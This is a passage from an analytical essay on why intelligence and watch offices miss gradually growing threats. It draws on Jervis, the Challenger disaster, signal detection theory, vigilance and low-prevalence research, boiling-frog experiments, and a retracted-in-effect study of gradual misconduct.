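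Fitting evidence to an existing belief can be reasonable. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, points out that no theory accounts for every fact, so revising a well-supported one after every report that conflicts with it would be unwise. Evidence about another state's intentions also comes mixed with deception and with what Roberta Wohlstetter, writing about Pearl Harbor, called noise. Churchill and Chamberlain each fitted Nazi moves to an existing view of Hitler. Jervis sees no basic difference in how they handled the evidence, although Churchill's view was correct.

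### Evidence that arrives in pieces

Jervis, who developed these ideas in a 1976 book, also proposed that contradictory evidence changes minds less when it comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once. People can overlook each small conflict, call it unimportant or add an exception to their belief. When the evidence comes all at once, the contradiction is much clearer.

Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Ten independent reports then come in, each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about 91 percent. The officer reaches the same answer by updating the estimate after each report and starting from the new figure each time. But if the officer dismisses each rise to 2 percent as negligible and returns to 1 percent before the next report, the estimate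 never goes above 2 percent.

US intelligence agencies found a similar problem when they reviewed how they had performed before the 1973 war. According to a passage of the review that Heuer quotes, analysts were often hastily comparing the day's material with the previous day's instead of systematically considering the accumulated evidence. Comparing today only with yesterday is also how a shifting baseline works, so the review supports both explanations.

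The experimental evidence for Jervis's proposal is mixed. In *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues gave 930 US residents invented study results about psychological hypotheses. People changed their beliefs more when they saw the results together than in sequence. But in *Evidence affects hypothesis judgments more if accumulated gradually than if presented instantaneously* (2011), Whitman and Woodward found that evidence changed people's probability ratings more when it came in three portions than all at once. Their participants were weighing quantifiable evidence for two competing hypotheses, not defending a long-held view of an enemy. Jervis's proposal may apply only where people are already committed to an answer.

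Having to state a view repeatedly may commit people to it. In *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) had about 1,000 people read about a murder suspect, whom most at first thought innocent, and then 12 weak pieces of evidence of guilt. Some gave a verdict only at the end, while others also gave one after every one, two, three, four or six pieces. In the first of two experiments, people who gave more verdicts were generally more likely to say "innocent" every time, even though each question was another chance to switch. In the second, a single interim verdict had the opposite effect, and only more frequent questions slowed the change of opinion.

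Yearsley and Pothos explain the result with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring something changes its state. A simpler possibility is that people wanted to be consistent, because they had to justify each verdict and then saw a reminder of it. Under either explanation, an analyst who has to write an assessment every day might be slower to change it than one who writes once a month.

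### Schools of thought on surprise attack

Wyss uses the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl's division of the literature into three schools. Traditionalists regard failures as natural and inevitable, because analysts have cognitive biases and leaders are often unwilling to believe a warning. Reformists blame bureaucratic defects, such as rigid barriers between offices, and are more hopeful about reorganization. Contrarians think the main problem is a lack of good intelligence. One of them, Ariel Levite, argues that accurate warnings may not have existed beforehand, and that observers with hindsight call anything that resembles the later event a signal.

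The contrarian argument challenges both this section's explanation and recalibration. If the border officers had only vague hints, neither a fixed belief nor a moving standard is needed to explain their inaction. Dahl notes that general warnings are surprisingly easy to get but too vague to act on, while precise ones are more useful but much harder to get. A large number of warnings is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Wyss concludes that each school explains part of what went wrong before October 7.

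Betts, a traditionalist, argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganization can prevent every failure, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms decay. Since leaders may dismiss a correct estimate, an intelligence failure is also a failure of policy. In a note, Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and reputedly boasted of having been wrong only twice.

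Betts also argues that the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems. One remedy is to assume the worst, but calling up the border reserves for all 25 gatherings, at $2 million each time, would cost $50 million, which is more than the $40 million the reserves would have saved in the attack.

Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Jervis recommended this, preferably using someone who believed the unpopular view. Before the missile crisis of 1962, some ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo such as missiles. Jervis thought that only a person trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this. But a devil's advocate will usually be wrong, as Wyss points out, and colleagues may come to treat the objections as a ritual. Israel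 had such a unit in 2023 and was still surprised by the Hamas attack that October.

Betts makes a good case that some failures will always happen, but does not show how many a reform could prevent. Recalibration could still contribute to these failures, because Betts attributes the major ones mainly to leaders' psychology, which includes getting used to a threat.

### The Challenger launch decision

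In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why they kept approving flights, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she called the process the *normalization of deviance*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that nobody was playing "Russian roulette". Engineers analyzed the damage, saw later missions succeed and gradually accepted more erosion.

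In *System Effects*, a later chapter that also covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan explains why the danger was hard to recognize at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage went beyond the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect it to happen again. Other damage was so frequent that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Since engineers and managers had followed all the rules, they were convinced they had done everything possible for safety.

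Vaughan also blames pressure to keep to the launch schedule and what she calls *structural secrecy*. By this she means that the organization's structure kept people from seeing how serious the erosion was, although nobody concealed it. The four levels of review before each launch relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each approval became a basis for the next one up the hierarchy. NASA halted flights for other, clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its staff had not become indifferent to danger in general.

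This looks very much like a shifting baseline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that, under NASA's system for tracking anomalies, only those "outside the data base" received attention. Damage that was out of range on one flight could therefore be within range on a later one. Unlike the fishing communities, NASA moved its standard through formal decisions, with evidence and signatures, and its staff knew the history of the seals. The commission found, however, that they had not analyzed that history carefully.

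Normalization of deviance is therefore best understood as an organizational form of shifting baseline, in which the standard changes through official decisions rather than through forgetting, as it does elsewhere. Schedule pressure and structural secrecy are separate causes that help explain why nobody moved the standard back.

Challenger gives weaker support to the view that prior belief is the main cause, because confidence in the seals grew largely out of the flights themselves. Those flights were also less reassuring than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, the same number as the harmless exercises at the border. With the even prior used earlier for false alarms, that record still leaves a 1/26 chance, or about 4 percent, that the next flight will fail.

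### A first signal compared with a tenth

If prior belief is the cause, people should dismiss the first signal of a new kind as readily as the tenth. Suppose a neighboring army's exercises at the border include field hospitals for the first time. An officer who is merely used to the exercises should react, because the hospitals are new. An officer who is certain that the neighbor will never attack will probably decide that the army is training its medics.

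The playing-card results suggest that a first signal can even be harder to recognize than later ones. Jervis notes that once people had correctly identified one altered card, they recognized others much more quickly. Habituation would predict the opposite, a strong response to the first card and weaker responses to later ones. Vaughan's engineers also discounted some damage because it was unprecedented. The Hamas plan is a less useful test because it was not wholly new to Israel. According to Wyss, a secret Israeli memorandum from 2016 had already referred to an earlier attack plan.

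However, repetition can produce the belief. An officer may be certain that the neighbor is peaceful because 20 exercises have ended harmlessly, and would then dismiss the field hospitals too. An experiment could get around this by using officers who are new to the post. Half would get a briefing that the neighbor does not intend to attack, and half would get none. Within each group, some would read ten reports of routine exercises before the report of field hospitals, and the others would read only the report of field hospitals. If belief is the main cause, the briefing should affect how officers judge the field hospitals much more than the ten reports do.

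If shifting baselines were the main cause, new staff should be worse at recognizing a threat's long-run growth. Heuer instead expects that an analyst new to a country may see what colleagues have overlooked for ten years. Schreiner and colleagues found that people who considered themselves expert in a topic changed their beliefs less, which fits Heuer's expectation, although their participants were laypeople.

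The months before the 1973 war suggest that belief was not the only cause. According to a note in Betts's article, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when it came. If a fixed belief had been enough to make them dismiss warnings, they should have dismissed the warnings in May too. The chief of staff, David Elazar, challenged the intelligence officers in May and turned out to be wrong. The false alarm strengthened the position of those who already believed that Egypt would not attack, and by October Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the officers.

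## Lost sensitivity or a higher threshold for alarm

When a warning office that used to catch most threats starts missing half of them, its officers may have lost sensitivity, or they may only have adopted a stricter criterion for raising an alarm. *Signal detection theory* can be used to tell which happened, and psychologists have applied it to people on watch since the early 1960s.

### Two curves and a cut-off

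Suppose officers in a watch office review every gathering of troops at the border and combine everything they see into a single impression of how threatening it looks. Harmless gatherings vary, so the officers' impressions of them form a bell-shaped curve. Impressions of gatherings that lead to an attack form a second curve, higher on the scale of threat. The curves overlap because some harmless exercises look alarming and some attackers prepare discreetly. The officers sound the alarm whenever their impression is above a cut-off on this scale, called their criterion.

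The hit rate, *H*, is the share of attacks that the office warns about. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless gatherings for which it sounds the alarm. (The false alarm ratio in the tornado studies is a different figure, the share of *warnings* that prove false.) A lower cut-off produces more hits and more false alarms, and a higher one produces fewer of both. Sensitivity and criterion are then

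$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Likewise, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.02) is about −2.

If the cut-off is *k* standard deviations above the average harmless gathering, then z(*F*) = −*k*. The average gathering before an attack is d′ above the average harmless one, so z(*H*) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting z(*F*) from z(*H*) leaves d′, the distance between the two curves. The value of *c* is how far the cut-off is above the midpoint between the curves, so it is positive when the officers lean toward silence. This assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide.

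Suppose the office starts with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, and its hit rate later falls to 0.50.

| State of the watch office | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if only the criterion has risen | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Later, if the officers have lost sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The hit rate is the same in both later cases, so only the false alarms can show what went wrong. In the last row, the officers have not moved their cut-off, but *c* still rises to 0.5. It rises because the curve for attacks has moved closer to the harmless one, which shifts the midpoint from which *c* is measured.

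Ordering officers to report sooner could restore the original rates if their criterion has risen but their sensitivity hasn't changed. If d′ has fallen to 1, the order would restore the hit rate to 0.84 only by raising the false alarm rate to 0.50. Over the 24 harmless gatherings in the border story, that would mean 12 false alarms instead of about four. Officers who have lost sensitivity need rest, better sensors or an easier way to compare reports.

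A high criterion can also be correct. Combining the formulas with the cost-loss rule gives the best value of *c* for a base rate *p*, a precaution that costs *C* and an avoidable loss *L*:

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{L-C}\right).$$

Suppose reserves cost $2 million and would save $40 million in an attack. If d′ is 2 and one gathering in 25 leads to an attack, the best *c* is about 0.1, close to where the office began. If only one gathering in 150 led to an attack, the best *c* would be about 1, and the office would be right to accept missing half the attacks.

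### The vigilance decrement

People on a long watch detect fewer and fewer of the occasional signals they are watching for, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study in the laboratory to Norman Mackworth's work in 1948, which found a robust decline after the first half hour. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced the decline or prevented it. (The effect of the telephone call resembles dishabituation.)

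In 1963 two teams used signal detection theory to explain the decline. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found lower sensitivity. John Swets reviewed some 30 further applications in the 1970s and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter over time. When sensitivity (d′) fell significantly, the drop was about 20 percent. In the watch-office example, a fall of that size with no change in false alarms would lower the hit rate from 84 to about 73 percent, so it could not by itself explain a drop to 50 percent.

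Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listening for a slightly louder tone lost sensitivity at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. People listening for a tone inside a burst of noise lost none at either speed. An officer judging whether this month's exercise is larger than usual also relies on a remembered standard, but monthly exercises come far too slowly to produce this effect. The effect is more relevant to a lookout watching a busy camera feed.

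In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and concluded that lost sensitivity was much more common than researchers had believed. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms even at the start. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, a stricter criterion then looks the same as lost sensitivity, because the false alarm rate can hardly fall further. Suppose the true d′ is 4 throughout a watch, and a stricter criterion lowers the hit rate from 0.84 to 0.50. An observer this sensitive would probably raise no false alarms in 200 harmless events, early or late. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers often replace a rate of zero with 1/(2*N*), here 1/400. The calculated d′ then falls sharply, from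 3.8 early in the watch to 2.8 late in it, even though the true d′ stayed at 4.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. To get more false alarms from one group, they included some names of creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets than names of household objects are. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they calculated it from all the words. When they used only the targets and these similar words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

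Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on a nontraditional task. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature and consider it unwarranted to reject lost sensitivity in every kind of vigilance task. But they accept that very low false alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't.

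Watchers may also stop watching altogether some of the time. If the officers in the example ignored the border during 40 percent of the gatherings and worked normally during the rest, their hit rate would fall to 0.50 and their false alarm rate to about 0.10. The formulas would give a d′ of 1.3 and a *c* of 0.6, which looks like both lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although the officers' sensitivity and criterion had not changed while they were watching.

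*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* separates these lapses from the other two causes. In the experiment, 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, under conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. Their criterion became stricter and their lapses more frequent, but the data were decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis of an earlier study found that its apparent loss of sensitivity resulted from using the wrong statistical model. A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported cause of the vigilance decrement, and lapses probably account for some of what earlier researchers took for lost sensitivity.

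### Targets missed because they are rare

Attacks are rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 percent in a simulated baggage check, the miss rate rose fourfold. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

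Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's screening queue. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital.

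False positives were 20 percent in the hospital and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the hospital and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had differed, false positives in the hospital should have been about 10 percent. The difference between 10 and 20 percent is five mammograms out of 50, so the apparent difference in sensitivity could be chance. Reading real patients' scans in a queue also differs from taking part in an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference in misses.

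A larger body of evidence suggests that the criterion shifts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not significant. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

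Lapses of attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A commander who responded by telling officers to lower their threshold for alarm would get more alarms only from those who were paying attention.

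### Concepts that widen when examples become rare

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same shift occurred even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, or offered them money for consistent answers. In other experiments, people judged a wider range of faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected a wider range of research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

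Levari and colleagues ran one experiment in which examples became more common, which is the more relevant case for a growing danger. When they raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, the students' idea of blue narrowed. If the same holds for threats, officers who see alarming exercises more often may stop regarding the milder ones as alarming. This would be a shifting baseline produced in a single session. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiment involved only 22 students and did not use faces or proposals.

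Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found one reason why rarity can have opposite effects, in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent and, in one of two conditions, told people after each answer whether it was right. People who got feedback became stricter about what they called blue, as in the low-prevalence effect, while people who didn't became more lenient. Sensitivity (d′) stayed largely the same in both conditions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often, think they have become too strict, and correct for it. They suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and try to make fewer.

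People do not always become lenient without feedback. In a second experiment, which used shapes instead of colors, people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen their concept. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the strictness without making people lenient.

A warning office gets uneven feedback. Nearly every day passes without an attack, which confirms that officers who kept quiet were right and should make them stricter about predicting one. They seldom learn whether an ambiguous exercise was practice for a real invasion. Over a long peace, the same officers might therefore describe ever smaller incidents as threatening but become less willing to say that war is coming. This is extrapolated from experiments with dots and shapes, but an investigator could look for the pattern in old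 reports.

### Why war warning rarely allows the measurement

The first obstacle to calculating d′ for a real warning office is the small number of attacks. Few offices have faced even ten. If an office had faced ten attacks and warned of five, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). This uncertainty alone covers about 1.8 units of d′, while the two explanations in the watch-office example differ by only about 1.

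Calculating the false alarm rate requires counting the times officers considered a warning and rightly stayed silent, which few archives record. The investigator also has to decide what counts as an occasion for a warning. Three false alarms in two years are 12.5 percent of 24 monthly gatherings but only 0.4 percent of about 730 days. With a hit rate of 50 percent, d′ would be about 1.2 if each gathering is an occasion and 2.6 if each day is.

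Successful warnings can also make an office look worse. Suppose an enemy masses troops 100 times and intends to attack 20 of those times. The office performs as it did at the start of the example, but its warnings bring out the reserves, and the enemy then calls off half of the attacks the office warned about. If those warnings are recorded as false alarms, the office will have a recorded hit rate of about 0.72, a false alarm rate of about 0.24 and a d′ of 1.3 instead of 2. If the reserves always deterred the enemy, the recorded hit rate would be zero, because only attacks that nobody warned about would take place. For the same reason, the lack of an attack in May 1973 does not by itself prove that Israel's commanders were wrong to expect one.

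Even an accurate estimate of d′ would depend on the enemy as well as the officers. Egypt's yearly exercises before the 1973 war moved the two curves closer together, so even the best analysts would have found them harder to separate. Comparing experienced analysts with equally skilled newcomers, as in the experiment proposed for habituation, could show whether the experienced analysts had become less sensitive. If the newcomers did no better on the same reports, the enemy's disguise would be the more likely cause.

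### Records and planted test cases

Better records would make some of these calculations possible. Each time enemy forces gather, officers could write down the probability of an attack before they know the outcome, whether or not they issue a warning. An investigator could then use the log to calculate hits and false alarms at several cut-offs, such as 5, 10 and 20 percent. Vigilance researchers collect confidence ratings for much the same reason. The log should also list any precautions taken, in case captured documents or defectors later reveal that the enemy called off an attack. Forecasts of more common events, such as border raids or missile tests, would supply more data, although skill at predicting raids may not extend to predicting wars.

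Planted test cases could supply known answers sooner. The mammogram study shows how this can work. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted case, and the system revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. A warning office would need a similar safeguard to stop a fictitious report before anyone called up reserves. With 50 harmless test cases, officers who had only become stricter, as in the example, would raise about one false alarm, while those who had lost sensitivity would raise about eight.

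Test cases seem more useful for measuring performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms. This pattern suggests a lower criterion, so such bursts might help officers whose criterion has become too strict but would do little for those who have lost sensitivity.

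Planted reports also have to resemble the kind of attack the testers expect. In 1973 an Israeli test might have featured preparations at Egyptian airfields, and analysts could have passed it and still missed the ground assault. To keep 50 hostile test cases at 1 percent of the workload, an office would have to handle about 5,000 items, which is feasible for people who sort individual messages but not for a committee that assesses one exercise a month. A single planted report also can't test whether officers notice a slow buildup, because that would take a series of fictitious reports over many months.

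## Gradual change compared with sudden change

Researchers can test in the laboratory whether gradual growth dulls the response to a threat by increasing the threat in steps for one group and presenting it at its final size all at once to another. If so, the first group should react less at the end. Creeping normality and the moving-baseline model both predict this, but few experiments have made the comparison.

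### The boiling frog

In a popular story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, while a frog in cool water that slowly heats up stays until it dies. The story has some basis in 19th-century experiments. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, slowly heated frogs in water. The frogs whose brains he had removed stayed where they were, but a frog with its brain intact tried to escape when the water reached 25°C.

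Two later experimenters reported that even normal frogs would stay in the water if it warmed slowly enough. In 1888 William Sedgwick concluded that their results differed from Goltz's because they had heated the water much more slowly. The table adds two modern accounts.

| Experiment | Heating rate per minute | What the frogs did |
|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869, intact frog | 3.8°C | Tried to escape at 25°C |
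| Heinzmann, 1872 | Just under 0.2°C | Reportedly did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875, two frogs | 0.12–0.13°C | Stayed and eventually stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, 1875, another frog | 0.13°C, then 0.6°C | Tried to escape after the heating sped up |
| Victor Hutchison's account of modern research, 2002 | About 1°C | Grow more and more active, then jump out if they can |
| Bullfrogs in São Paulo, 2018 | 0.17–0.87°C | All 15 healthy frogs left |

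Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians respond to heat, called the legend "entirely incorrect". The legend is also wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water would jump out, because it would die at once.

The boiling frog story is false for healthy frogs. The slowest heating in São Paulo was about as slow as Heinzmann's, and the frogs still left, although they were in a dry container rather than water. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died, so an animal in poor condition may behave differently. Fratscher heated two frogs even more slowly. Nobody seems to have repeated that test, but two frogs are little evidence against the other results.

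The healthy bullfrogs left at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, regardless of how fast they had warmed up. They apparently responded to a fixed level of heat, whereas an animal with a moving baseline would have tolerated more heat when the temperature rose slowly. In a later study, slower heating even made ants leave at a lower temperature.

### Rats and rising tones

In 1969, Michael Davis and Allan Wagner found that rats startled least at a loud tone of 120 decibels if they had first heard a long series of tones that gradually got louder. A second group had first heard the same series in random order, and others had heard tones of constant loudness.

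The random group makes this a good experiment because those rats heard just as much noise, so the difference must have come from the order of the tones.

A moving baseline cannot fully explain the result, because the rising series also reduced the response more than constant 120-decibel tones did. On that account, rats that had heard only 120-decibel tones should have found another one normal. Dual-process theory explains the result better. In this theory, constant loud tones raise general arousal, but a rising series begins with tones too faint to do so, and the response has already weakened by the time the loud tones arrive.

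The results in rats suggest that habituation can occur even when a stimulus grows, if it starts mild and increases in small steps. The growth of the border exercises therefore does not necessarily count against habituation as an explanation.

However, a startle is a reflex, so a weaker one does not show that the rats failed to hear the tones getting louder or considered them harmless. Reflexes and deliberate behavior can even change in opposite directions. Götz and Janik (2011), in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, found that repeatedly startling animals with a sound made them avoid it more. They also describe how an intense sound that starts suddenly causes a startle, while one of similar intensity that builds up more slowly causes only a defensive change in heart rate.

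### Inflated estimates of a jar of pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment most often cited on how gradual change affects human judgment. The experiment tested whether people who check others' work, as auditors do, are more likely to let cheating pass if it grows slowly.

In the first of their four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in rounds 11 to 16.

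In those six rounds, people who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of the estimates, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen the jump. The effect of the jump soon weakened, with approval in that group rising from 3 percent in round 11 to 37 percent in round 16. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may have got used to the inflation or begun to doubt their own judgment.

Participants had little financial reason to approve a $14 estimate that they knew was wrong. Approving it paid 56 cents, or 4 percent of the estimate, but the one in ten chance of being checked and penalized $5 cost them 50 cents on average.

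A second study, with 74 people, tested whether participants had missed the inflation or had noticed it and allowed it. After 12 rounds of approving estimates, they estimated the contents of the jar themselves and were paid if they were accurate to within 10 percent. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23. The slow rise had therefore raised participants' own estimates, but only by about a quarter of the inflation.

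That shift is too small to explain most of the approvals. An estimate of $14 is within 10 percent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. Judging by the spread of the gradual group's answers, only about one person in nine believed it held that much, yet 59 percent of the group had approved a $14 estimate in round 12. Many of them had apparently signed a statement they did not believe. Gino and Bazerman nevertheless attribute at least part of the effect to a failure to notice, partly because of their two later studies.

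Some of the participants who were misled may also have been reasoning sensibly. Participants did not know whether an estimate came from the experimenter or from another participant. Someone unsure what $10 in pennies looks like could take a steady rise in the estimates as a sign that the jar was getting fuller, whereas a jump of $4 between two similar photographs would look like a mistake.

### A failed replication

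These results are no longer reliable evidence. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Francesca Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report where their data came from.

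Gino was accused of unethical behavior in 2021 and in 2025 became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). That does not show that anything was wrong with the data on pennies, but the failed replication alone is reason for doubt.

The paper also contains a small statistical error. Its second study compares approval rates of 43 and 12 percent and reports a test statistic of 24.10 for 200 decisions. But 74 people making two decisions each produce 148 decisions, and 24.10 results from treating the two percentages as counts out of 100. The correct figure is about 17.8, which is still highly significant, so the error does not explain the failed replication.

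Other experiments on misconduct concern people's own behavior. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which some people misreported more when their pay incentives rose gradually than when they rose abruptly. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) describes a similar process, in which people excuse slowly growing offenses by disengaging from their moral standards. These findings may not extend to people watching an adversary, because they have not done any earlier cheating that would give them a motive to excuse the next step.

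Rose and colleagues' own experiment studied observers by asking auditors to judge the risk of fraud. The auditors did not react to evidence that an executive had already broken a minor rule, which suggests that they overlooked an early step. But the experiment compared this executive with one who had broken no rule, so it cannot show whether the auditors would have reacted more to a sudden change.

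### Under-reaction to shifts in a series

Even when a situation changes all at once, the evidence may arrive gradually. An army could decide on war in a day, and officers across the border would learn of it through a series of ambiguous reports. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people detect such a change. Their experiments show when people underreact and when they overreact to evidence of a change, but they do not compare gradual with sudden change, so they cannot settle whether gradualness matters.

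In the first experiment, 40 people watched a computer draw red and blue balls, ten in each trial. The balls first came from a mostly red bin, but before any draw the computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw, *q*, which ranged from 2 to 20 percent. They also knew the mix of colors in each bin, and so how many times more likely the mostly blue bin was to produce a blue ball. This ratio, *d*, was 1.5, 3 or 9.

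If *p* is the probability of a switch before a draw, the correct probability *p′* after a blue ball is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p + q(1-p)}{(1-p)(1-q)} \times d.$$

The fraction on the right is the odds of a switch before anyone sees the ball, and *d* is the strength of the new evidence. With *q* = 2 percent and *d* = 1.5, a blue first ball raises the probability of a switch only from 2 to 3 percent. With *q* = 20 percent and *d* = 9, the same ball raises it from 20 to 69 percent.

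Participants did not distinguish enough between such settings. Massey and Wu estimated from a statistical model that participants treated a 2 percent chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4 percent, and a 20 percent chance as if it were about 10 percent. They treated evidence with a ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2.1, and evidence with a ratio of 9 as if it were about 5.5. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect* because people attend to the signal but not enough to the system that produced it. The pattern was strongest early in the session but persisted to the end, even though participants learned after every trial whether and when the switch had happened.

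People raised their estimates too little after blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of *q* and *d*. In percentage points, the shortfall was largest where switches were common and the evidence was clear. A typical blue ball there should have raised the estimate by about 23 points but raised it by about 12. Where switches were rare and the evidence was weak, it should have raised the estimate by about 6 points but raised it by about 2. However, people made about half the correct adjustment in the first case and only about 40 percent of it in the second. These two cases therefore support system neglect less than the statistical model does.

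System neglect makes a prediction that is hard to reconcile with blaming warning failures on gradual change. A border that has been peaceful for decades, watched by sentries whose counts are off by 10 percent, is a stable setting with weak evidence, so officers there should be relatively prone to over-reacting to a slightly larger exercise. They should under-react most in a volatile crisis with clear signs of attack. However, real officers also have to estimate *q* and *d*, and if they put the chance of war far too low, they may under-react for that reason alone.

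### Unseen changes and accepted changes

The clearest direct evidence that gradual change weakens people's response comes from the experiment with 12-second fades, in which viewers often failed to see the change. The rats also responded less after a gradual rise, but nobody knows what they noticed. Most people who approved the inflated estimates in the penny experiment seem to have seen the inflation and accepted it, but the original result may not be real. No dependable experiment has yet shown that people who can see a threat growing judge it less serious because it grew in steps.

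A better experiment could include a random group, as the rat study did. One set of officers would read monthly reports of an exercise growing from 1,000 soldiers to 3,000. A second set would read the same reports in shuffled order, except that the last report would stay last. A third would read of 1,000 soldiers every month until a final jump to 3,000. All of them would then say how large the exercise had been a year earlier and whether they would issue a warning. Officers who gave the right number but would not issue a warning would have accepted the growth, while those who thought the exercise had always been about 3,000 would have missed it.

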